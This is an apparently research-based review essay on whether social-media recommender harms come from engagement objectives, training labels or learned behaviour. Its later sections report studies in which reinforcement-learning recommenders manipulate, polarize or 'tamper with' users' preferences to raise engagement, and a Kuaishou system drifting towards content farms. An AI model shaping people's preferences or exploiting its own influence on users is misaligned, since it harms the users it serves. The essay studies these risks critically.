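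The evidence for the fall in polarization is modest. The result passed the 5% significance threshold, but it was one of ten main outcomes. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, in January 2025, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. The estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, which is reassuring, but the study was too small to tell which ranker worked best.

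Meta's 2020 studies detected no effect, and the team thinks this is because those studies tested different algorithms. That may be right, but the average effect here is only 0.027 standard deviations, and Meta's studies could easily have missed an effect that small.

### Did people use the platforms less?

A platform is more likely to adopt a new ranking if users don't spend less time on the platform as a result. The clearest evidence that a change can reduce that time comes from an experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues, one of whom describes it in ProMarket. For six weeks in the summer of 2022, 742 people used a browser extension that tracked their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid every post and comment with a toxicity score of 0.2 or more, meaning that at least two in ten people would probably call it toxic.

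That group spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the largest effect on Facebook and the smallest on YouTube. The group spent some of the time saved on other sites, such as Reddit.

The threshold was low, so the extension also hid many posts that most people wouldn't have found toxic. The 9% loss is therefore the result of a broad filter, and a platform that demoted only the worst posts might lose less. Hiding comments also leaves less to read, which could shorten visits whatever the comments contain.

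Stray and colleagues found that their rankers cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but raised it by 0.32 on X. The paper's subtitle, which describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", fits the result on X but not those on the other two platforms. The team doesn't know why X differed. Some people may have moved to X from Facebook, much as users in the toxicity experiment moved to Reddit.

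The other two experiments found no significant effect on use, but neither could have ruled out a loss large enough to matter to a company. In the preprint of Piccardi and colleagues' study, people shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and even this drop of more than a third wasn't significant. Brady and colleagues found no difference in weekly logins, and take this as a sign that a platform can reduce toxic content without losing activity. But they had required participants to log in twice a day, which gave people who would otherwise have stopped logging in a reason to continue.

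Time on a platform is also a poor guide to whether people are better off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts again, and by this measure some toxic posts left them worse off. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time on X rose while users' reported experience across the platforms got slightly worse.

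### Testing an objective and testing exposure

These experiments test different possible causes of harm, and Brady and colleagues tested the objective. They wrote the scoring rules themselves, so the difference between their engagement and diversified feeds shows the effect of changing the rule while the posts and predictions stay the same. Their engagement feed also used far less machine learning than X's ranker. It matched posts by similarity and popularity and still amplified outrage, so a feed can amplify outrage without a complex model that has learned unintended patterns.

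Even so, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of the objective from those of the model. If the objective was to get each participant to engage, there is no sign that the engagement feed achieved it. Participants didn't log in more, and they didn't engage more with the toxic and emotional posts that it amplified. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with such posts, so a more accurate predictor might have shown fewer of them. Some of the extra outrage may therefore come from using popularity with other people as a crude stand-in for the participant's own engagement, and not from rewarding that engagement. The evidence for this is weak, because for most kinds of content the data rule out only very large changes, such as a doubling of engagement.

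The results also don't show how much of the outrage on X or Facebook comes from those companies' objectives. One referee asked whether the engagement feed was meant to imitate existing platforms or simply to maximize engagement. The feed broadly resembles those platforms' feeds, but it has no separate weights for replies, reshares and likes.

Piccardi and colleagues tested how people react when they see more or fewer hostile posts. As in the chronological-feed experiments, the result would be the same whether X showed those posts because of its weights, its model or the accounts people followed.

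In their data, which cover only posts that X had already selected, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Taken at face value, this means that an engagement objective would explain why X promotes politics but not why it would favor hostile politics. But if the ranker selects only posts with high predicted engagement, the hostile and moderate posts it selects will draw similar engagement, even if the two kinds differ across all posts on X.

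Combining the two experiments gives a rough idea of how much an engagement objective might contribute to polarization. Suppose X's ranking inflates hostile posts by 37 to 80%, as much as Brady and colleagues' engagement feed inflated outrage. Then 27 to 44% of the hostile posts on X are there because of the ranking. Removing 91% of hostile posts warmed feelings towards the other party by 2.11 points, so if the effect is proportional, removing only the share due to ranking would warm them by about 0.6 to 1.0 points. This calculation mixes two platforms and two definitions of objectionable content, but it suggests that an engagement objective could increase hostility by an amount too small for most experiments to detect.

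The Prosocial Ranking Challenge falls somewhere between the two kinds of test. Each ranker had its own objective but worked on posts the platform had already picked. Uprank Bridging could promote a thoughtful post only if the platform's ranking had put it among the top few dozen. Add News avoided this limit by bringing in posts from elsewhere, so its effect may come from the news itself rather than from a change in ranking. The average effect across all five rankers can't be attributed to any single objective.

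Hiding toxic posts was another test of exposure. Over the six weeks, the platforms' algorithms kept selecting as much toxic content for the treated group as for everyone else, even though those users could no longer react to it. If the rankers had relied mainly on each person's own reactions, the supply of toxic posts should have fallen. The posts may have ranked highly because they were popular with other people, which would fit the Bluesky finding that posts from outside a user's network were more toxic. But the platforms may also have treated hidden posts as unseen, in which case their models had nothing to learn from.

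### Phones and creators

The browser experiments probably understate what a platform could achieve, because extensions don't work in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only through the website. Stray and colleagues recruited people who used the platforms on a computer, but those people could still open an unchanged feed on their phones. If they did three-quarters of their scrolling there and the effect grows in proportion to exposure, changing the phone feeds too would reduce polarization by about 0.11 standard deviations instead of 0.027, though nobody has tested this.

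The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team also expects that the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because creators would then adapt to the new ranking. The browser studies, like Meta's 2020 experiments, changed too few feeds for creators to adapt. The toxicity experiment offers some support for a wider benefit, since people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic.

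Creators might also learn to exploit a new ranking, as publishers did when Facebook began to reward comments. The Bluesky posts that counted as both constructive and outraged typically made a reasoned political argument and added a sentence of condemnation. So if a platform rewarded constructive posts, a partisan account could keep the condemnation and add just enough reasoning for the classifier to label the post constructive.

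## Is the fault in the goal or in the behaviour used to measure it?

A company that cares only about its users' happiness could still build a feed they regret using. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a bowl of potato chips. A guest at a party eats nearly the whole bowl, and a considerate host refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away. The host can't tell which from how much the guest ate. Platforms have the same problem because they learn what people want mostly from their behaviour.

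Many people report this kind of regret. In the survey for Brookings' *Digital addiction* (2026), social media and smartphone use ranked among the top self-control problems people reported, alongside saving money, exercising and managing their diet.

### A platform that wants its users to be happy

Kleinberg and colleagues' model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 2 is thoughtful and decides whether to open the app. The model treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

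Four numbers describe a visit. An item is worth v on average to system 2 while its interest lasts, and W is what the user gives up by not doing something else. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. The probability that an item appeals to system 1 is p, which the paper calls "moreishness". The expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected benefit to the user, S, are then:

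T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the extra items that system 1 goes on to view. Each extra item brings no benefit and a loss of W. If S would be negative, the user stays away, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items and gains 2 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its content.

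| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.909 | 0.80 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish than that | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that records only the length of visits sees the same rise, from five items to nine, whether the user has gained 8 units of value or lost 4. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, engagement climbs steadily and peaks just before the user suddenly quits, when the visit is worth nothing to them.

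Tracking whether people return would be of limited help. The user in the model comes back whenever S is above zero, so retention is the same at a benefit of 10 as at a benefit of 1. Real users differ, though, and some would quit well before others, giving a firm that tracks retention an earlier warning.

In this model, engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Some moreishness can help if the tempting items are also the better ones. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could find out what kind of content it has by asking people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also hard to stop watching.

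The model assumes a benevolent platform to isolate one kind of mistake, so it gives no evidence that any real platform is benevolent. It also assumes that people can predict their own overuse and that a visit leaves their tastes and habits unchanged. It does show that better intentions wouldn't be enough. If a firm that wanted happy users and a firm that wanted long visits both judged changes to the feed by the length of visits, they would make the same changes, and nobody could tell from the result which firm was which.

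*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* provides some experimental support. It compares recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on their ideal preferences, meaning what they wished they wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on actual preferences and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. This suggests that a firm might profit from catering to ideal preferences, although people's stated intention to return is weaker evidence than a record of their returning.

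### Clicks don't record how much a choice was worth

The measure can fail even if users never act on impulse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose the option they value most. In each round, the system shows two items and the user picks one or neither. Everyone likes popular items moderately. Most people mildly dislike niche items, but a few love them. A click shows that an item was the best option available, but not how much better it was.

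When the fans of niche items are rare enough, the system gets the most clicks by showing two popular items every time, so it never identifies those fans. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one item of each kind and stops showing niche items to people who pass over them. How much engagement the second policy loses depends on the weight the platform gives to future rounds. In the table, a weight of 0 means only the current round counts, and a weight near 1 means the next round counts almost as much.

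| Weight on the next round | Change in engagement | Change in user benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

Giving up about a thousandth of engagement raises user benefit by more than half, but that gain is an average over very unequal results. If one user in 100 is a fan, the model sets the value of a niche item at 99 for that user and −1 for everyone else. Nearly all of the gain goes to the fans. The other 99 users get a slightly worse pair of items, typically for a single round, and then the same popular items as before. In the model, fans also enjoy niche items more when fans are rarer, which keeps the average gain large. In simulations with other distributions of taste, the conflict between engagement and benefit appeared only when few enough people liked the niche items.

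The 53% figure is therefore not an estimate for a real platform. The asymmetry is more believable, because trying one unfamiliar item next to a familiar one has little downside and occasionally finds something a person values highly.

### What Twitter users said about their timelines

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

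The table gives the difference between the engagement-based timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | 0.27 |
| Hostility towards the other side | 0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 |
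| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred what the ranking chose, so engagement was some guide to what they wanted. It failed on politics, where they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked timeline to leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms choose rankings that bring people back. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness and anger.

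The study didn't record whether participants engaged with the tweets they said they didn't want. Twitter's model may have predicted correctly that they would reply to an infuriating tweet, or it may have been wrong. Like other comparisons with a chronological feed, this one can't separate the effects of the objective from those of the model.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. This exploratory timeline had less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. The reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. People's feelings about the two parties didn't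 differ significantly between the two timelines.

The researchers had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so they may have had few civil tweets from the other side to include. The drawback also looks avoidable, because when they used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

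### Values and replies on X

If behaviour misrepresents what people want, some kinds may do so more than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a study of 715 American users, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences among likes, reposts and replies. The study prompted Nikita Bier's statement about X's reply predictor.

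Participants answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A language model then rated which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Epstein and colleagues compared each person's ranking of the values with how strongly each value was associated with a post being amplified, liked, reposted or replied to. They scored the match from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

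| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified by X's ranking | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Liked by the participants | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reposted by the participants | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Replied to by the participants | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts whose posts fitted their own values (a score of 0.302), with no difference between the parties. X's ranking tended to pick posts from those accounts that didn't fit (−0.150 overall). It favoured posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society over posts about caring and dependability. A replication again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.199), but a very slight match for Republicans (0.037).

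Epstein and colleagues trace the mismatch to replies. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but Twitter's published weights had counted replies far more heavily than likes. On this account, Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, X's model learns this pattern, and the feed then shows them more such posts.

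The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than that for the mismatch. The study is observational, so nobody changed the reply weight or asked some participants to stop replying. Epstein and colleagues write that future work must test the mechanism. The analysis of people's own actions used 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the scores in the last row of the table depend on about 65 replies, divided between two parties. The weights are also from 2023, while the feeds are from autumn 2024.

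The sizes of the scores don't fit well either. For Democrats, the posts X amplified matched their values much less well than the posts they replied to, and the posts they liked and reposted matched well, so a mixture of those three actions wouldn't obviously produce a score of −0.229. With so few replies, the estimate is noisy, which would tend to pull the score for replies towards zero and could explain the gap. Alternatively, X's ranking may promote what is popular across all users. The posts with the most total engagement fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so such a ranking would show Democrats many posts they disliked even if they never replied to any.

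Reverse causation, in which people reply to disagreeable posts because X shows them so many, can't be the whole explanation. People saw the posts they liked and reposted under the same conditions, and those posts did fit their values.

In the paper, likes and reposts made up 93% of the recorded actions, and both went mainly to posts that fitted people's values. Stanford HAI, which partly funded the work, states in its summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures don't support that. Because most of the actions X recorded matched people's values, the choice of label and weight looks more important.

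### Two algorithms at one company

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) compared two recommenders at the same company. They hypothesized that people show more bias when they act quickly, and that an algorithm trained on quick actions would therefore learn more bias than one trained on considered actions.

The researchers began with a laboratory task in which 981 people chose films recommended by strangers, who were randomly given names suggesting their race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds, while the others had 15 minutes and a slower clock. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the others. A ranking algorithm trained on the rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions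 higher than the rest, compared with about one position higher for an algorithm trained on the unhurried choices.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the algorithms again differed, with gaps of 3.3 and 1.9 positions, but the men's own choices showed no significant bias in either condition. The estimated bias was slightly smaller for those in a hurry. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which can expose and enlarge a bias too small to detect in the raw data. That is plausible, but the first experiment is still the only direct evidence that hurrying made people more biased.

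The researchers then audited two parts of Facebook. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from what people do while scrolling. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from decisions about whom to add. In a separate survey, users reported giving more thought to adding friends than to interacting with posts.

Participants shared their screens over a video call while assistants recorded the first 60 posts and, for some participants, the first 60 suggested friends. Among posts that American users said they equally wanted to see, News Feed placed those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher. The researchers detected no difference in People You May Know and could rule out one larger than about 0.19 positions. In India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap in News Feed was 1.11 positions. They detected no gap in People You May Know, but with 200 participants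 they could have missed a gap of up to about 0.84 positions.

Both products belong to the same company, so its desire for profit can't by itself explain why only one was biased. But the comparison doesn't prove that quick behaviour was the reason. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in other ways. The comparison also adjusted for a different rating in each product. Users rated how much they wanted to see each post, but for suggested friends they rated how familiar the person was, which isn't the same as wanting to add them.

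The most useful figures come from 104 users who also showed their ten most recent interactions with posts. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that News Feed showed, and 59.9% of the ten that users had last reacted to or commented on. The ranking was therefore more biased than users' stated wishes but less biased than their behaviour. This would be expected if the model had learned from behaviour and other signals had diluted the effect. But people can react only to posts they see, so the ranking had already influenced the 59.9% figure.

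Agan and colleagues' results suggest that ranking posts by what users say they want would show them more posts by friends of other races. In Milli and colleagues' study, ranking this way showed users fewer tweets from the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party partly deliberately, but favour their own race in a feed mostly automatically. If so, asking people what they want will remove some biases but preserve others.

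### A fault in the label

Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone will reply to a politician's post, but the person wishes they had never seen it. The model has learned its task, and a more accurate model would find more such posts. The error is in the training label, which counts the reply as a success.

The business goal may not be at fault either. A company that wants people to enjoy its site and return could count all replies, or only replies that people were glad to have written. Engineers can choose between these measures without anyone reconsidering the company's goal, and counting all replies is much easier. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the general error as predicting one thing while hoping for another. In one of its examples, an algorithm learns a radiologist's in-the-moment diagnoses, although its designers wanted the radiologist's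 considered judgement. Predicting patients' health costs to find out who is sickest is a similar mistake.

This is still an outer alignment failure, but a firm that blames the objective in general may change the wrong part of it. In the invented example from the first section, Twitter could rank the holiday photo above the politician's post by cutting the reply weight, but that would also devalue friendly conversations across the site. Suppose instead that the model learned to predict only friendly replies, and that one in eight replies to the politician was friendly. With the weights unchanged, the politician's post would fall from 0.550 to about 0.08 and the photo would keep its 0.195. In July 2026, X raised the value of replies between friends, which uses friendship as a rough sign that a reply is friendly.

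A better label needs information that behaviour alone doesn't supply. Agan and colleagues propose asking a small sample of users how much they wanted to see particular posts, training a model to predict where behaviour and wishes diverge, and using its predictions to correct everyone's ranking. A platform without survey answers could compare a more automatic action, such as lingering on a post, with a more deliberate one, such as sharing it after reading to the end. Both corrections assume that the more considered response shows what the user truly wants. Agan and colleagues concede that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain, and people may also give answers that make them look good.

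It also matters how long a faulty label has been in place and who knows about it. An engineer who counts every reply because replies are easy to count has made a technical mistake. Once managers know that angry replies are filling people's feeds, as Bier said X did, keeping the label is a decision about what the company will accept to get engagement, so the fault is partly in the goal.

Some harm would remain even if a firm had a perfect record of what users want. In the study by Milli and colleagues, the tweets participants chose for themselves attacked the other side about as often as the tweets Twitter had chosen for them. A ranker that gave users exactly what they wanted would have no fault in its label or its predictions. Anyone who objected to the result would have to argue that a feed should also serve people other than its reader.

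## Have recommenders learned harmful behaviour that their objective did not reward?

The best-documented harms so far trace back to a weight in the objective or a training label that people at the firm chose. To show that a harm came from what the system learned, researchers would have to keep the objective fixed, change the model, its training data or its planning horizon (how far ahead it counts rewards), and find that the harm changes. If the harm stays the same whichever model the firm uses, it more likely comes from the objective or the users.

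Even that isn't enough, because a better model can cause more harm by raising the firm's chosen score more effectively. The harmful behaviour must also fail to raise the score. Few proposed examples meet both conditions, and the most famous one probably doesn't.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system built to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by showing people what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so making users more extreme can increase clicks. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* quotes the passage, in which Russell names the resurgence of fascism as one consequence.

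Suppose a user clicks on 10% of the posts that match their current tastes. They would click on only 6% of angrier posts at first, but after they had seen 20 of them, their tastes would shift and the rate would rise to 14%. The recommender would lose 0.8 clicks on average over those 20 posts and then gain 0.04 clicks per post, so it would break even after 20 more. A system that chooses each post only by that post's chance of a click would never show the first angrier one. A system that maximizes total clicks over several hundred posts might, if it could learn from its data that showing angrier posts leads to more clicks later.

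Engineers usually set the horizon with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. In this example, the detour increases the total discounted reward only if the factor is above about 0.966.

### Incentives that a learner may or may not find

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains that a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It can do the latter by changing what existing users like or by driving away the unpredictable ones. The incentive to do this may exist without affecting the system's behaviour, because a learner that gets no feedback on the later effects of its choices can't learn to exploit them. The paper calls such an incentive hidden and shows that a change in the training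 method can reveal it in the system's behaviour.

Their simplest test is a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the agent's score in the current round and adds a full point in the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points a round, and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers trained the agents to maximize only the current round's reward, so the agents should have defected, and with ordinary training they did.

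The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, though none had planned ahead. Those that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier choices, so they scored better and the training method copied them.

Another result comes closer to a purely learned fault. Krueger and colleagues trained agents without population-based training, using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. They set the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate reward counted. In three of five runs, the agents still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. An agent's current action usually matched its previous one, so its estimate of the value of cooperating included rewards from earlier cooperation. Cooperating lowered the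 score the agent was supposed to maximize, and the runs that went wrong differed from the others only in their random seed. But this game has only two actions, and nobody has shown the same error in a live feed.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users whose interests the article didn't match became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender's accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the audience. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, which suggests that only a fairly capable learner can exploit the incentive.

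The simulation by Krueger and colleagues shows that the amount of drift can depend on the training method when the metric stays the same. They built the drift into the simulation, so it can't show that news readers behave this way.

A firm's A/B tests loosely resemble population-based training, because the firm builds its next versions of a feed from whichever did best, though firms compare few versions at a time and launch tests are short. If one version makes its users easier to engage, it does better in the test, even if every model in the test predicts only the next click. The researchers' remedy was to rotate learners among environments so that none benefits from its own influence. The equivalent for a firm would be to reassign users between versions during a test. The remedy worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

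### Simulated users who change

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested Russell's idea more directly in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented simulated users' preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. At each step a user picked an item from a list, then shifted their preferences partly towards what they expected the recommender to offer. Users chose less randomly in some regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there.

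The researchers compared a one-step policy with a reinforcement learning policy, which is trained by trial and error to collect reward over a whole sequence of actions. They scored the recommendations by users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Policy | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
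|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the one-step policy, but its recommendations were worth nothing by the users' original standards. The one-step policy shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less. A system that doesn't plan ahead can therefore still change people's preferences by repeatedly serving what they currently choose.

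The penalty favoured recommendations that users would also have valued if they had kept their starting preferences or had been shown random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but a firm probably would not, because the long-horizon policy lost 30% and ended up with less engagement than the plain one-step policy.

They also trained a model to forecast preference shifts using only past choices, as a real platform would have to. Its estimates were sometimes far off, but it ranked the policies correctly. The researchers assumed, however, that they knew roughly how preferences turn into choices.

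Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on the incentive, and that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Their claim is much weaker than the one in Russell's book.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) found a similar pattern in a small simulation of political news. A Q-learning recommender consistently polarized users with its early recommendations, which made its later ones more successful. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering, and argue that it is hard to prevent by design because a user's opinions affect future clicks but never appear in the system's records. For example, two students may click on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of interest and the other because friends are in the photos. The system records identical histories, although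 it may be changing the students in different ways.

Shaping users can also slow training and drive users away. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a simulated recommender that its designer built to polarize people. It first won users' trust with content they liked and then moved them towards an extreme. It took longer to train than a recommender without this aim, and nearly half of the politically centrist users left. A firm that tracks retention would notice losses that large, but it might not notice a gentler version of the same policy.

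### A fault in the objective that a better learner finds

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the designers told the system to raise engagement, and changing people's preferences raised it. The long-horizon policy raised engagement more than the one-step policy did. By the conditions set out at the start of this section, that is a failure of the objective. It doesn't show until a learner is capable enough, or looks far enough ahead, to discover that changing preferences raises engagement.

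The planning horizon is hard to classify because it can come from the objective or from how the system learned. If engineers choose a discount factor of 0.99, they have decided that clicks a hundred posts away matter, and the horizon is part of the objective. If they choose a one-step objective and the training method rewards long-run influence anyway, as in the cooperation game, the horizon comes from how the system learned. Krueger and colleagues call all of this a specification problem. In their view, the metric specifies only the ends, and the choice of learning algorithm helps determine the means.

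The difference matters to a firm that wants a fix. Shortening the horizon would remove the reward for the detour in the invented example, without anyone having to decide which preference changes are bad. But it would also remove the reward for good recommendations whose benefits come later, such as an introduction to a subject that a user comes to love.

### The case for doubt

According to the blog post that quotes Russell, a sufficiently sophisticated system would shape its users, but present ones probably don't. Changing someone's preferences is hard, the post argues, so any resulting gain in predictability would be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also points out that introducing someone to a new channel makes their next clicks easier to predict without changing what they want. Simulations like Carroll and colleagues'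 can't answer this objection, because their designers decide how easily the simulated users change.

Vendrov and Nixon wrote in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that recommenders built around clicks and time spent were extremely addictive and contributed to political radicalization. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the sources for such claims were poor. In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

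Shah also doubted that recommenders have much in common with the systems that worry AI safety researchers, which would make plans for situations they had never encountered. This is a good objection to applying Russell's claim to a ranker like X's. Such a ranker scores each post separately, so nothing in its scoring favours getting fewer clicks today in order to get more next month.

Vendrov replied that a small but growing share of recommenders used reinforcement learning and could produce new sequences of actions in pursuit of a goal. Shah thought that most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before. Shah may be right, but a system that repeats what worked will still repeat sequences that changed users, even without foresight, if those sequences earned more reward.

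### Reinforcement learning in live recommenders

Several large platforms have since tested or deployed reinforcement learning, so the argument no longer depends only on simulations. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest, 2025) provides the clearest test of the planning horizon. It compared two ways of ranking videos in an experiment on 40 million users. One used the predicted chance that a user would save the next video, and the other used the expected total saves over the rest of the session.

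The longer horizon raised saves by 3.69%, the number of videos watched by 8.85%, and watches of at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Long watches rose more than four times as much as saves, although only saves counted towards the reward. The most likely reason is that users have to keep watching in order to save anything later, so holding their attention became a way to get more saves.

This is good evidence that the horizon alone can change a live system's behaviour a lot, but it isn't evidence of preference shaping. Ben Ayed and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.75, which makes a save 20 videos away worth about 0.3% of an immediate one. The detour in the invented example needed a factor above 0.966. The system also trained on simulated sessions that ended when the user left, so the user's behaviour the following week could not affect its reward. The paper doesn't measure harm, though it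 reports no change in diversity and fairness metrics, without giving figures.

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning don't always optimize over a long horizon. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) use it to choose only the next item, with rewards from a fixed model that scores each candidate. Knowing that a platform "uses reinforcement learning" is therefore not enough to know which rewards it adds up or over what period.

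Some platforms do pursue longer-term effects. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a two-month test on a fifth of the users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest changed its training signal to credit a recommendation with the engagement that followed it, and saw statistically significant gains after three to four weeks. Neither result shows whether the systems changed what users wanted. The gains at Kuaishou are so small that its system is very unlikely to have learned a powerful way to do so, unless the effect takes much longer than two months.

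### Side effects at Kuaishou

Kuaishou has published the most detailed account of how reinforcement learning changed a live recommender. Its system, OneRec, generates a video's identifier piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates a sentence. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the system handled about a quarter of requests after testing.

One unwanted behaviour clearly came from training, although the reward hadn't favoured it. Most of the identifiers the model could output don't belong to any video, and the original model had learned to avoid those. After reinforcement learning, fewer than half of its outputs matched a real video. Lowering the probability of poorly rated videos had also made some valid identifiers as unlikely as invalid ones.

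The engineers then added a reward for valid outputs. When they applied it only to the five most likely of the 128 candidates, those five soon became fully valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When they applied it to five random candidates instead, overall validity reached 95%. The fault harmed the service more than its users, but it meets both conditions, since the training produced behaviour that the score didn't reward.

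A more worrying side effect was greater exposure to content farms, which mass-produce clipped and recycled videos. Without additional filters, OneRec showed significantly more of these videos than the old system did. Kuaishou reduced their exposure by 9.59% by cutting the reward for them once they exceeded a set share, and watch time held steady. The report doesn't establish why exposure had risen. The videos may have earned high scores because people watched them, in which case the objective caused the rise. The scoring model may instead have overrated them, or the old system may have had better safeguards. Changing the reward would reduce exposure in all three cases, so the fix doesn't identify the cause.

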